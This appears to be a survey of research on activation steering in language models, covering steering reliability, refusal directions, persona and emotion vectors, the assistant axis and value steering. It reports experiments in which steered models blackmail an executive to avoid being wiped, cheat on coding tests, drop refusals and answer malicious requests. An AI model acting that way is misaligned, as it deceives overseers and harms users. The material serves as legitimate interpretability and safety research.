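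Steerability varied widely within every dataset. For corrigibility towards a neutral goal, most questions clustered around a high value. For myopia, they formed two clusters, so few questions were near the average. In some datasets, one of the two clusters had negative steerability, which helps explain how nearly half of the inputs could be anti-steerable.

Biases towards "Yes" and towards particular letters explained part of this. Even though the letters were shuffled, the corrigibility vector worked better when the wanted answer was B, and a vector for self-awareness as a language model worked better when it was A. The letter changed how far the same vector moved the model. This is separate from models' familiar tendency to favour a certain letter, which can be measured before steering and corrected for. In some datasets, letters and yes/no wording accounted for much of the variation, while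 in others most of it remained unexplained.

Some behaviours barely responded to steering. Tan and colleagues repeated the search over layers for the worst datasets and almost always arrived at the same layer as before, so the choice of layer did not explain the failures. They suggest that the datasets may have been too small or poorly made, that the model may not represent these behaviours linearly, or that what people call one behaviour may be several in the model. In the last case, a single vector would average over largely unrelated behaviours.

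The datasets ranked similarly by steerability in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (where 1 would mean the same order). This suggests that which concepts are steerable doesn't depend only on the model. But both models were given the same questions, so the correlation doesn't fully separate the effect of the concept from that of its dataset. A better set of questions about an "unsteerable" trait might give a different result.

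To test whether the vectors still work when the prompt changes, Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Datasets that were steerable under the original prompt tended to stay steerable, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but the vectors were less effective on average. They also transferred somewhat better between prompts when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both. This is a drawback for safety work, where people most want to steer a model into conduct it doesn't normally show.

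### Letters or meanings?

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), a follow-up on Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets, also concludes that steering does not work for every behaviour. It attributes this to whether the model represents the behaviour as a clear direction in its activations. Vectors built from only 5 to 30 examples varied too much by chance to show whether the way the prompts were written made a difference. Panickssery and colleagues used at least 290 examples, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain their mixed results.

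Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined the letter problem more directly in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*. They built vectors from questions about whether an act is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting, with A always standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then kept each vector fixed and changed only which letter stood for which answer in the test questions. A vector that favours "expected" should favour whichever letter now stands for that answer if it encodes the meaning, but should keep favouring C if it encodes the letter.

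When the answers were relettered, the steering vector mostly continued to favour the target answer's old letter. Under the original lettering, steering raised the target answer's lead over its rival by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale. Across the five other letterings, the average gain was about 3.4 for the target's old letter and only about 0.3 for its meaning. A component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length produced 96.3% of the letter effect. When X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3 replaced A, B and C, the vector favoured the third symbol, as it had favoured C.

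The letter effect that Gao and colleagues found may not extend to all multiple-choice steering. They built each vector under one fixed lettering, which shuffling is meant to avoid. They also steered about three quarters of the way through each model, and the letter effect emerged mainly in later layers. Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B well before its halfway point. On a dataset of everyday moral judgements, with vectors applied at middle layers, the effect followed the meaning more than the letter. Still, a high score under one lettering doesn't show whether the vector controls the letter or the meaning.

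### From multiple choice to free text

Tan and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions because earlier work had found that multiple-choice results generally agree with those from free-text answers. Later results support this for some behaviours but not others.

Steering works fairly well for sycophancy. Raj had a judge score free-text answers, and the average sycophancy score rose from 1.35 under negative steering to 2.29 with no steering and 2.77 under positive steering. The refusal score was 2.62 without steering, and it fell under both negative steering (2.25) and positive steering (2.51). Steering in either direction raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08, possibly because any disturbance makes a model's facts less reliable.

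Raj also saw some answers fail to finish, a kind of damage that a one-letter answer cannot reveal. In 12 of 288 matched sets of answers, at least one answer had not ended by the 4,096-token limit. All 12 cases involved Llama 3.1, seven under negative refusal steering and five under positive hallucination steering.

Gao and colleagues retested the original published vectors for Llama 2 on the original open-ended questions. Three language models judged the answers, and human annotators checked a sample of 180. Scores rose by 1.60 for hallucination and 1.11 for sycophancy, but there was no clear effect on refusal (−0.13). In all three sets of experiments, adding the vector increased sycophancy in free text but did not increase refusal. Hallucination also rose in all three, but Raj's result with the opposite sign makes it doubtful that the vector caused the increase.

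A vector that works in multiple choice may fail in free text because it has to affect a whole answer, not just a single token, while the model also conditions on what it has already generated. It is also not obvious where to extract the vector. *Sweep Less, Steer More* considers the position just before the answer begins, the last token of the answer, and the average over all its tokens. The first may capture only what the model is about to do, and the last may summarise whether the behaviour persisted.

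The ranking of methods does seem to carry over. When Im and Li took their vectors from written answers in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, difference-in-means came first on most datasets and second on the rest, much as it had in multiple choice. The ranking helps in choosing a method, but it is not evidence that a given behaviour can be steered.

### One direction for refusal, or several?

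Refusal appears to be among the hardest behaviours to steer in free text with these vectors, but among the easiest with other methods. Arditi and others (2024) found that a single direction carried much of the difference between refusing and complying, and that removing it made models answer requests they would normally refuse. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) compared five steering methods on three models and found that suppressing refusal worked much better than reducing hallucination or social bias. Contrastive activation addition was again weak on refusal. Since other methods succeed, its weakness must come from its vectors or the way it applies them, and is little evidence about refusal as a concept.

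Siu and colleagues did not test steering towards refusal, because earlier studies had found that strengthening the refusal direction makes a model refuse everything, including harmless requests. This suggests that the direction represents the act of refusing more than the judgement about which requests to refuse. A safety engineer would want to strengthen that judgement, which a vector for the act can't do by itself.

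Several later studies cited by Siu and colleagues, including one by Wollschläger and others, suggest that refusal occupies a space of several dimensions rather than a single direction. A model might refuse because a request is dangerous, illegal or about someone's private life, and it could encode these reasons partly separately even though they lead to the same kind of answer. This is consistent with the earlier finding, since removing one direction could block most refusals even if other directions also contribute to them.

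*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) raises a separate problem, which is that adding a fixed vector doesn't adjust for how much refusal a prompt already triggers. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, like the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, where 0°C is 32°F. If refusal works this way, its strength depends on the distance from a reference point. Researchers have to measure that point, because a value of zero along the refusal direction may not mean no refusal.

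### Conflicting results on sycophancy, and a failure on deception

Several groups have steered sycophancy, but in 2024 Paulo et al. and van der Weij et al. both failed to reproduce the effect. Panickssery et al.'s own fine-tuning experiment may partly explain the conflict. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on the sycophantic answers to their multiple-choice questions, then tested it on new questions of the same kind. It chose the sycophantic answer only 44% of the time, worse than guessing. After the same training for each of the other six behaviours, the model chose the target answer 84% to 100% of the time.

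If training on the answers themselves can't teach a model to pass the test, a steering vector that fails it may not be at fault. Those questions came from two collections, one about views on language research and one about politics, and the right sycophantic answer depends on who the user claims to be. The free-text questions were simpler, such as whether the model shares the user's belief in healing crystals. Two groups could thus get opposite results because one tested whether the model can infer what a user would like to hear, and the other tested whether it goes along with what the user has just said. (Persona vectors, which target character traits, offer another route to both sycophancy and hallucination.)

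Deception has been harder to steer. Clymer and others tried to uncover and steer it in 2024 and failed. One failed attempt is weak evidence, but suitable contrastive pairs are also hard to build, because they need examples in which the model really tries to mislead someone. A model that lies on request is following an instruction, so the vector may encode role-play instead of deception. Unprompted deception is rarer and harder to label, because whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the model takes to be true. The gains on TruthfulQA don't show that deception can be steered, since its questions are about mistakes that people commonly make in good faith.

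### Side effects on other behaviour

Even a vector that changes the intended behaviour may change others too. Siu and colleagues call this entanglement and measured it on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, all from 2024. They steered refusal, hallucination and bias, and tested each steered model on 18 datasets that also covered social behaviour, reasoning, morality and political views. If y is a score before steering and y′ the score after it, the two main measures are

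effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y), over the datasets for the target

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)²), over all the other datasets

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. A rise from 0.80 to 0.90 counts as 50%, because it closes half the distance to a perfect score. Entanglement is the root mean square of the changes in the other scores, so increases and decreases both add to it, and large changes get more weight. If three other scores change by −0.10, 0.02 and 0.02, entanglement is 0.06, although the plain average of the changes is −0.02.

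The best methods for suppressing refusal were more than 50% effective on Llama and Qwen. No method reached 20% effectiveness on bias, perhaps because the models already scored well. Steering hardly changed how often Gemma and Qwen made up facts, but two methods improved Llama's accuracy by roughly half.

Of the other abilities, reasoning changed least, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviour and moral and political judgement changed most, by more than 10% on Llama and about 5% on the other two models. In the worst case, a score for social behaviour fell by 76%. Suppressing refusal most consistently made models more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations, and it lowered scores for commonsense morality by up to 26%. Agreement with toxic statements rose sharply in Llama but hardly changed in Qwen, so suppressing refusal did not reliably make models more bigoted.

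Political views shifted in ways that were hard to predict from the steering target. Steering against hallucination moved one model's answers by as much as 28% towards the left and another's by 25% towards the right. These shifts are measured from each model's own starting point, so they don't mean that either model ended up at an extreme.

The side effects also depended on how Siu and colleagues built the vector. In Llama, two methods reduced made-up facts, but one also made the model more faithful to documents in its prompt and the other made it less faithful. If the model's concept of hallucination were tied to faithfulness, we would expect both vectors to shift faithfulness in the same direction. Siu and colleagues suspect that superposition is the cause, but say their experiments can't confirm it.

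All these figures come from a cautious set-up that discards any vector that changes the model's predictions on ordinary prompts too much. Without that filter, steering was stronger for refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. Conditional steering, which intervenes only when a prompt's activations resemble those of the prompts it is meant for, was as effective for refusal as unfiltered steering, with side effects close to those of the cautious set-up. It worked poorly for bias, because questions about bias look so much like ordinary ones that the intervention switched on when it shouldn't have. When Siu and colleagues used conditional steering to make Llama more faithful to its documents, the model also became more willing to answer harmful requests, more biased and less moral.

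## Can personality, emotion and character be steered?

Personality traits, emotions and characters are broader targets than refusal or corrigibility because each should affect many kinds of behavior at once. An anxious model, for example, should hedge its claims and avoid risks whatever the topic. Researchers can steer models to write open-ended text that scores higher on many of these traits. It is harder to show that steering changes a model's behavior as well as its tone, and the best evidence that it can comes from work on emotions.

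### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. Chen, Arditi and others introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and much of the later work on steering personality builds on it. To use it, a researcher only has to write a short description of the trait.

As Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *PERSONA*, a language model turns this description into five pairs of system prompts, forty questions and a scoring guide. One prompt in each pair calls for the trait and the other suppresses it. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt to build the vector, and the other half are used to test it. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) also have a judge score the answers used to build the vector from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and for coherence, and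 they discard any that score too low on either.

The researcher then averages the residual stream over all the tokens of each answer and takes the difference in means between the two groups, which gives a vector for each layer. Finally, the researcher adds the vector at the layer where it works best while the model answers the remaining questions, and the judge scores the answers.

These vectors come from activations over whole answers, so they can't encode a preference for the letter A or B, as vectors from multiple-choice questions can. But like vectors for deception, they may partly encode instruction-following, because the positive examples come from a model told to be evil or anxious. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that the best layer and coefficient differ from concept to concept, so testing every trait at one fixed layer can make some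 look harder to steer than they are.

Chen and others developed the method on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and used the vectors to steer text, monitor changes during fine-tuning and filter training data. Moskvoretskii and colleagues later steered OLMo-3 7B, a 2025 model with published training checkpoints, for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Vectors began to work after 0.22% of pretraining, though humour barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished chat model, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final vectors. This is another sign that different directions can have the same effect.

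Researchers can also use a persona vector during fine-tuning to stop a model from picking up an unwanted trait from its training data. In this method, called preventative steering, they add the trait's vector during training and remove it afterward. Because the vector already supplies the trait, gradient descent shifts the weights less toward producing it.

Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserved accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, point out that a knowledge test can't detect changes in safety. They tried the method for sycophancy and hallucination on three models, using three safety benchmarks. It still changed refusal behaviour, by an amount that depended on the trait. Preventative steering can therefore also have side effects like those Siu and colleagues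 found when steering finished models.

### Do questionnaire scores and conduct move together?

Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Feng and colleagues built a persona vector for each end of each trait, such as "outgoing" and "solitary" for extraversion. A judge then scored free-text answers from 0 to 100. These are the results for six of the ten vectors at four coefficients:

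| Trait | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The model already scored near the top of the scale for "calm" and "dependable", so the vectors could only lower those scores. Self-interest barely rose, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. That explanation seems incomplete, because developers are unlikely to encourage carelessness either, yet the score for "careless" jumped from 2.8 to 83.8 at a coefficient of 1.

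Feng and colleagues also steered the model while it took a 44-item personality questionnaire. They turned each item into a scenario and had the judge rate the model's response, because models often describe themselves differently from how they behave. For most traits, scores rose roughly linearly with the coefficient, and adding the vectors for "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Their two tests therefore compare one set of written answers with another, and provide little evidence about how models describe themselves.

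In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) come closer to comparing how a model describes itself with how it behaves. They had Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and explain its answers. They then put the explanations into new prompts, recorded the model's activations, and fitted a linear regression to predict each trait score from those activations. They used the regression weights as steering vectors.

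The researchers tested the extraversion vector by asking the model to choose the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten, half extraverted and half introverted. The best version of the vector moved the choices steadily from one kind to the other as the coefficient increased. The researchers saw little change in open-ended answers, such as a reply to an unhappy customer, but they only read these outputs and did not score them.

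The two studies had different results for open-ended text, possibly because their methods differed. Frising and Balcells added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, whereas Feng and colleagues steered while the model was writing. Adding the vector once before the answer begins may be enough to decide a choice between statements, but the effect may fade over several paragraphs. Regression weights may also be worse for steering than a difference in means, as Im and Li found for probes. Neither study scored the same steered model on both a standard questionnaire and open-ended conduct, so it is unclear how closely the two scores change together.

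A Big Five trait may also be too broad for a single vector. The questionnaire used in *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) divides the five traits into fifteen narrower facets, and a person can show one facet of a trait without another, such as being talkative but not assertive.

### Traits a model already has, and traits it lacks

Desirable traits start high and have no room to rise in a much larger set of traits too, not only in the table above. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) built persona vectors for 53 traits in two open models from 2025, Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it. A trait was steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. It was intractable if it started low and stayed low, or if they couldn't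 obtain a usable vector.

In Qwen, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and one was intractable. In gpt-oss, 18 were steerable, 29 were natural and five were intractable. All nine traits that suit an AI agent, such as resourcefulness and collaboration, were natural in both models. The largest gains were for exaggerated or undesirable styles, including hyperbole, sycophancy and hallucination.

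A "natural" trait may still be steerable. Zeng and colleagues only tried to increase each trait, and a trait that starts at 95 cannot gain 10 points. The scores for calm and dependable in Feng and colleagues' experiment suggest that a negative coefficient steers some natural traits well.

Whether a trait counts as "intractable" also depends partly on the method. The 52 traits counted for gpt-oss exclude evil because the model refused to write the positive examples. Zeng and colleagues then took a vector for evil from a less restricted version of the same model, and it increased the trait in the original. Some refusals remained because the original model's written reasoning identified where the answer was heading and then changed course.

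These results need some caution because gpt-oss was both the judge and one of the two models tested. It is somewhat reassuring that its scores followed the same pattern as GPT-4.1-mini's on three traits. More importantly, Zeng and colleagues did not compare their vectors with random ones of the same length. This omission matters most for hallucination, because Raj found that steering in either direction increased it.

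Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen with two trait vectors at once, testing all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both fell sharply in 40. In all 40 failures, both traits were steerable rather than natural. Both vectors were applied at the highest coefficient tested, so some of these failures may have occurred because the combined steering was too strong, not because the traits conflicted.

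### Emotions that change decisions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a frontier model from Anthropic and far more capable than the small open models common in this field. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, each story about a character who feels that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the activations from the 50th token onward and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed directions along which activations also varied in emotionally neutral text.

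The resulting vectors affected the model's stated preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model processed the description of an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with an equally rated rival would win about 77% of them after the "blissful" increase and about 15% after the "hostile" decrease.

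In one higher-stakes test, the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive may be about to wipe it and is having an affair. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the typical length of an activation led the model to blackmail him in 72% of trials, and subtracting "calm" at the same strength did so in 66%. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" gave a rate of 0%.

Another experiment measured how often the model cheated on programming tasks it could not solve honestly, by writing code that merely passed the tests. It cheated about 5% of the time with the "desperate" vector strongly subtracted and about 70% of the time with it strongly added. This is strong evidence that emotion vectors change more than tone. In the example given, the steered model cheated without any visible sign of desperation in its text, so a judge who scores the text for emotion could miss the effect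 entirely.

Steering a model more strongly toward an emotion does not always produce more of the behavior associated with it. Blackmail was most frequent with slight steering toward "angry" and declined as the steering grew stronger. With stronger steering, the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which left it with nothing to threaten. The anger had presumably not weakened, but the model no longer acted strategically.

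Steering with emotion vectors also had unwanted effects. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, while subtracting them made it harsher. When a user feared that his paintings predicted disasters, the model praised his gift if "loving" was added, but swore at him and demanded that he see a psychiatrist if "calm" was subtracted. Adding or subtracting one of these vectors may therefore not produce a model that disagrees kindly. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

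### Leaving the assistant behind

A chat model normally presents itself as an AI assistant. It can express a mood without dropping that character, but it has to drop it to play a pirate fully. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B for the direction that separates this default character from others.

Researchers had each of three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five prompts for each role. A judge identified the answers in which the model fully took on the role. The researchers averaged the activations for each role, averaged those averages across roles, and subtracted the result from the model's average activation as its ordinary self. The resulting vector is the Assistant Axis. It closely resembled the direction along which the roles varied most, and the order of roles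 along that direction was very similar in all three models.

Lu and colleagues tested what the axis controls with 50 professional roles that models usually adopt without giving up their identity as an AI. The models gave up that identity more often when steered away from the assistant. Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo when told to act as an economist, and as a debugger it called itself Alex Carter and claimed over ten years of experience. Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman identities. Under stronger steering, the models often wrote in a mystical, theatrical style, whatever role the prompt assigned.

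Steering towards the assistant made harmful answers considerably less common when prompts assigned the model a malicious character. Without steering, these prompts led to harmful answers in 65% to 89% of cases. The steered models often answered the question harmlessly instead of refusing.

Lu and colleagues also found that models drift along the axis without any steering, especially in conversations about a user's emotional troubles or about the model's own nature. To limit this, they developed activation capping, which changes an activation only when it has moved too far from the assistant:

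h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest value allowed along it. If τ is 5 and an activation has a value of 3, the formula adds 2v to bring it up to 5. An activation at 7 stays as it is. Capping at several layers at once in Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers to the malicious-character prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. These results come from the best of many settings, chosen using these same tests, so the benefit on new prompts could be smaller.

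The axis measures how far a model is from its default character, but not which character it has become. Lu and colleagues note that an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but that the demon gives more harmful answers. Steering a model into a particular role therefore requires a vector for that role, a prompt, or both.

### From a disposition to a particular person

Almost any character can have a disposition such as anxiety, so a model steered towards it can keep its identity and knowledge. A model steered towards being a pirate also needs a new identity, so it must answer questions about its past as a pirate and stop mentioning its developer.

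Steering a model to be Marie Curie requires all of this and a large body of facts. The model's answers should reflect that she was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes, but they should not draw on the structure of DNA, which scientists worked out two decades after her death. They should also express her opinions rather than those of a typical physicist.

To steer a model toward a public figure, a vector has to make the model use the right facts and hold back the rest, though it doesn't have to contain those facts, since the model may already have learned them. This may be why *What Can We Actually Steer?* found public figures harder to steer than dispositions. Personality scores are not enough to identify a person. Frising and Balcells averaged the activations of all characters with the same score on a trait, deliberately removing what distinguished them individually, so two people with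 the same five scores would get the same steering vector.

The boundary between role and disposition is not sharp, though, because a role brings dispositions with it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that vectors for critical roles such as a sceptic or a judge can reduce sycophancy, even though nobody built them for that purpose. The best of them achieved 68% of the reduction from a dedicated sycophancy vector on a Gemma model and 98% on a Qwen model. On a small set of factual questions, the sceptic and judge vectors introduced no errors. (Researchers have used persona vectors to change strategy in games too, as in *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026).)

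### Steering as a change of belief about the persona

Prompts can also change a model's persona, and Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a theory that covers both methods. They treat the model as if it held a belief about which persona applies. Examples in the prompt act as evidence for a persona, and steering changes how likely it was before any evidence arrived. If N is the number of examples and α the coefficient, the log odds of the persona are

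log odds = aα + b + γNᵏ

The constant b sets the starting point, a is the effect of the vector, and γ and k describe how fast evidence accumulates. Because k is less than 1, each new example adds less evidence than the one before. Converting log odds to probabilities gives an S-shaped curve.

Suppose that a = 1.5, b = −6, γ = 1 and k = 0.5. Without steering or examples, the log odds are −6, a probability of 0.2%. Steering with a coefficient of 2 adds 3 to the log odds, which raises the probability only to 5%. After 16 examples, the same steering raises it from 12% to 73%. The model needs 36 examples to reach even odds without steering, but only nine with it. The theory therefore explains why a vector can seem to have almost no effect in one context and have a large effect in another.

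Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 128 examples and five personas, including narcissism, psychopathy and moral nihilism. The formula's predictions for coefficients left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the results. But the researchers only asked the model whether it would make a given statement and measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", so they did not test open-ended behavior. They also restricted the coefficients to a range in which the effect kept rising. In another small model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

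The scores from Feng and colleagues allow a rough check of the theory on free text. If we treat the judge's scores for nervousness as probabilities, each step of 1 in the coefficient should add the same amount to the log odds. The three steps instead add about 0.7, 1.7 and 3.6. A judge's score isn't really a probability, so this doesn't refute the theory, but we shouldn't assume that the formula predicts how strongly a trait will show in a written answer.

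The theory may still help explain another result from Frising and Balcells. When they added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt, their vector no longer affected the model's choices, even at negative coefficients. According to the theory, the description was evidence too strong for the vector to outweigh. Stronger steering might have outweighed it, but the model wrote gibberish beyond a coefficient of 0.4.

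## Can values, goals and preferences be steered?

A trait describes how a model tends to behave, while a value is a reason it chooses one option over another. Suppose researchers steer a model towards valuing nature. If the steering changes the value, the model should pick a train over a cheaper flight when it books a trip, even if nobody mentioned the environment. If the model only talks more about rivers and forests, the steering has just changed the topic. Goals (outcomes that a model works towards) and preferences (rankings of particular options) should also show up in its choices.

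### Asking, dilemmas and actions

The most common test is stated endorsement, in which researchers ask the model what it wants or approves of. In one question that Tan and colleagues reproduce, a healthcare team offers the model influence over life-and-death decisions about patients. The model can either welcome the power as a way to provide fair care or ask for a lesser, advisory role. Such questions come from a collection that Perez and others published and that researchers still use. *DISCO* (2025), for example, takes 840 questions on power-seeking and 822 on wealth-seeking from it.

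Free-text versions have a similar limit. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), the judge rates each answer from 0 to 10 for willingness to gain or keep power, but the model never has a chance to take any. Researchers also borrow questionnaires written for people. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) tests both prompts and steering vectors on a Norwegian questionnaire about moral concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty.

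Dilemmas are more demanding because the model can't endorse both sides, but it still only describes what someone should do, and it may have seen well-known dilemmas in training. Games and agent tasks instead measure an action, such as how much money the model gives away. The blackmail and cheating experiments with emotion vectors were agent tasks, but most work on values uses simpler games, in which the "action" is a number in a short text and no real money is involved.

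### Training one vector to work in both directions

In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO) after noticing a problem with contrastive activation addition. Contrastive activation addition assumes that appending the letter of an answer leads the model to behave in line with that answer. But when they appended the letter for secretly keeping some buried gold, Llama 2 7B Chat went on to recommend honesty, even with the wealth-seeking vector added. The activation at the letter had apparently not captured wealth-seeking.

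BiPO is a form of output optimisation and uses complete answers instead of letters. Each training example has a question q, an answer T that shows the target behaviour and an answer O that shows its opposite. The vector v starts at zero. For each batch of examples, the method randomly sets d to 1 or −1, which determines whether it adds or subtracts the vector. The change in an answer's log-probability is

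g(r, d) = log P(r | q, with dv added) − log P(r | q, unsteered)

and training minimises

loss = −average of log σ(dβ[g(T, d) − g(O, d)])

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the steered model can move from the original. Adding v should make T more likely relative to O, and subtracting v should do the reverse.

With β = 1, a zero vector changes nothing, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If adding v raises the log-probability of T by 1 and lowers that of O by 1, the difference between the two changes is 2 and the loss falls to 0.13. If subtracting v has the reverse effect, the difference is −2 and d is −1, so their product is 2 and the loss is again 0.13. If subtracting v had the same effect as adding it, the loss would be 2.13. For very small vectors, adding and subtracting v already have opposite effects because the model's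 response is nearly linear, so training in both directions matters only for larger vectors.

### More talk of power and wealth

Cao and colleagues tested BiPO mainly on Llama 2 7B Chat (2023). GPT-4 rated the model's free-text answers from 1 to 4. The power-seeking score was 1.20 with the vector subtracted, 1.67 without steering and 2.38 with the vector added. Adding the wealth-seeking vector raised the wealth-seeking score from 1.46 to 1.89. MMLU accuracy was 0.459 without steering and stayed between 0.454 and 0.460 with the four persona vectors they checked.

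BiPO covered a wider range of scores than contrastive activation addition did, and it also steered conduct. Adding its compliance vector made the model answer 73% of malicious requests, while two vectors built from activation differences left that rate at 0%. Subtracting the compliance vector cut the success rate of an automated attack from 16% to 0%. BiPO's vectors also worked on two models that other developers had fine-tuned from Llama 2, one of them in Chinese.

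The power-seeking result is a clear but modest change in text, since 2.38 is still below the middle of the scale. One example also suggests that something besides the value changed. When asked whether it would want to be President of the United States, the unsteered model answered that it would not aspire to the role. With twice the vector added, it answered yes and explained what it could do for the country "as an American". Valuing power more would not explain why an AI assistant claimed a nationality. The vector may therefore have moved the model towards playing an ambitious person, which is closer to the personas of the previous section.

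Combining vectors gives another reason for doubt. Adding the power and wealth vectors raised the power score to 2.67 and the wealth score to 2.30, both higher than with the matching vector alone. The hallucination score also rose, from 2.64 to 3.24, when Cao and colleagues combined the hallucination vector with one for accepting less helpful, honest and harmless goals. Power and wealth may support each other as values, but part of the gain may come from a shared effect, such as weakening the model's tendency to decline as "a responsible assistant".

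### Different reasons for the same decision

Steering moral theories has produced an even clearer gap between a model's reasons and its choices. In *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models*, Tlaie (2024) tried to move Gemma 2B between Kantian ethics, which judges acts by duties, and utilitarianism, which judges them by consequences. He wrote one prompt stating that only duties matter and another stating that only consequences do. His method pushes the model's activations towards those for one prompt and away from those for the other, adjusting the push according to how similar the activations already are to each.

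He gave the model a dilemma about whether to report a criminal parent, intervened at each of its 18 layers separately, and sampled five answers per layer. Two stronger language models sorted the answers by ethical school. Utilitarian steering produced more utilitarian reasoning, and Kantian steering produced more reasoning from prior values. In the published example, however, the model recommended reporting the parent every time, and only its justification changed.

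The steering may still have worked, because a Kantian and a utilitarian can agree to report a criminal. But we can't tell from this experiment whether steering changed the model's principles or only its vocabulary. Tlaie's collection contains a better test, in which an attacker asks whether your friend is hiding in your house. Kant held that lying is wrong even then, while most utilitarians would lie. If the theory governs the model's decision, steering toward Kantianism and steering toward utilitarianism should produce different answers in this case.

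*Echoes of Deeds* (2026) measures choices more directly, through the probability that a model takes the moral action in a described situation. Steering could raise and lower this probability in seven models, even when the data used to build the vector excluded the area of life being tested. In five models, steering also worked in both directions on 200 situations from an independent collection. This is better evidence than a change in reasoning, but "the moral action" covers many values, and a vector for it may encode social approval more than any particular principle.

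### Does steering respect the relations between values?

Psychologists have classified values in more detail. Shalom Schwartz's theory arranges them in a circle, with compatible values such as achievement and power close together and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity far apart. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) builds vectors for Schwartz's ten basic values from about 100 pairs of texts and uses a gate to limit harm to the model's general abilities. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) takes its pairs from scenarios in which values conflict, which should help separate a value from the topic it usually appears with.

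The circle makes a useful test possible, because steering one value should have predictable effects on the others. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, ran this test with 20 values, mainly on Qwen3.5 9B, a model released in 2026. They compared seven steering methods and first looked at the vectors themselves. If two values are k steps apart on the circle, the theory predicts a similarity of

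cos(18° × k)

which is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. They subtracted the average of all 20 vectors, measured the similarity of every pair, and compared the order of the pairs with the predicted order.

| Method | How it finds the vector | Gain on the target value (points) | Match with the circle (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | Difference in means | 11.7 | 0.46 |
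| Sparse activation steering | Difference between SAE features | 10.0 | 0.51 |
| Gradient-based optimisation | Output optimisation | 9.6 | 0.11 |
| BiPO | Output optimisation | 8.9 | 0.12 |

All four methods made the model choose the answer that fits the value more often, but only the two based on activation differences produced vectors that resembled the circle. Raw activations, without steering vectors, scored 0.22. BiPO's advantage over contrastive activation addition also disappeared in this comparison. On Llama 3.1 8B, BiPO gained 6.3 points, while contrastive activation addition gained 17.6. But the comparison used base models and multiple-choice questions, while Cao and colleagues scored free text from chat models.

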